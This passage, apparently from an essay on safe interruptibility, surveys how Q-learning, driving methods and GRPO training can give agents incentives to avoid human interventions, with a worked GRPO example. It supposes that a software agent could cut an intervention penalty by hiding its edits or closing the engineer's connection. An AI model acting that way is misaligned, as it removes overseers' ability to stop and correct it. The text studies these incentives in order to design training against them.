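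The proofs assume that there are finitely many situations, that the agent can keep revisiting them, and that it explores enough to learn the value of every action. The supervisor may interrupt more and more often but must sometimes let the agent continue. Orseau and Armstrong also showed that an idealised agent that no real computer could run can be made safely interruptible in a much broader class of deterministic environments.

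The condition on exploration matters in practice. Peng and colleagues used a method that, like Q-learning, can learn from actions the policy did not choose, but their unrestricted car still came to rely on the expert to rescue it, possibly because the expert always stepped in before a crash and the car never experienced the crashes its own actions would have caused.

Pronovost and colleagues found a similar incentive in a simulation, even with no penalty for interventions. They recorded each emergency stop as the natural end of the run, so training assigned no value to anything that might have followed. The policy learned to avoid stops when it should have stayed close to its prior, and its success rate collapsed. They fixed this by estimating the value of continuing from the point of the stop, much as Orseau and Armstrong recommend acting as if the interruption would not happen again.

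These results don't carry over directly to language-model agents, which developers usually train with policy-gradient methods such as GRPO. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a repair, four with each of two approaches that would both always succeed. The engineer stops two attempts that use the first approach, which get a reward of 0. GRPO then gives the first approach an average weight of −0.58 and the second +0.58, so training moves the agent away from the first approach. If the developer leaves out the two stopped attempts, all the weights are zero. That is the right result if the engineer only needed the computer for something else, but it discards useful information if the engineer had seen a mistake.

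RLIF and the driving methods deliberately lower the policy's score when an expert steps in. This prevents dependence on the expert, but it also creates a more direct incentive to avoid intervention, and Q-learning's indifference to interruptions no longer helps. The simulated cars could reduce the penalty only by driving differently. A software agent with command-line access might also reduce it by hiding its edits or closing the engineer's connection.

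Lin and colleagues avoid part of this conflict by penalizing the scheduler for the use of automated help and basing the policy's reward only on the task. For the shop, the developer could likewise reward the agent for working repairs and penalize only the gate for using the engineer's time. The robot arm could not keep its operator from taking over, so the experiment doesn't show whether this arrangement would stop an agent from trying to.
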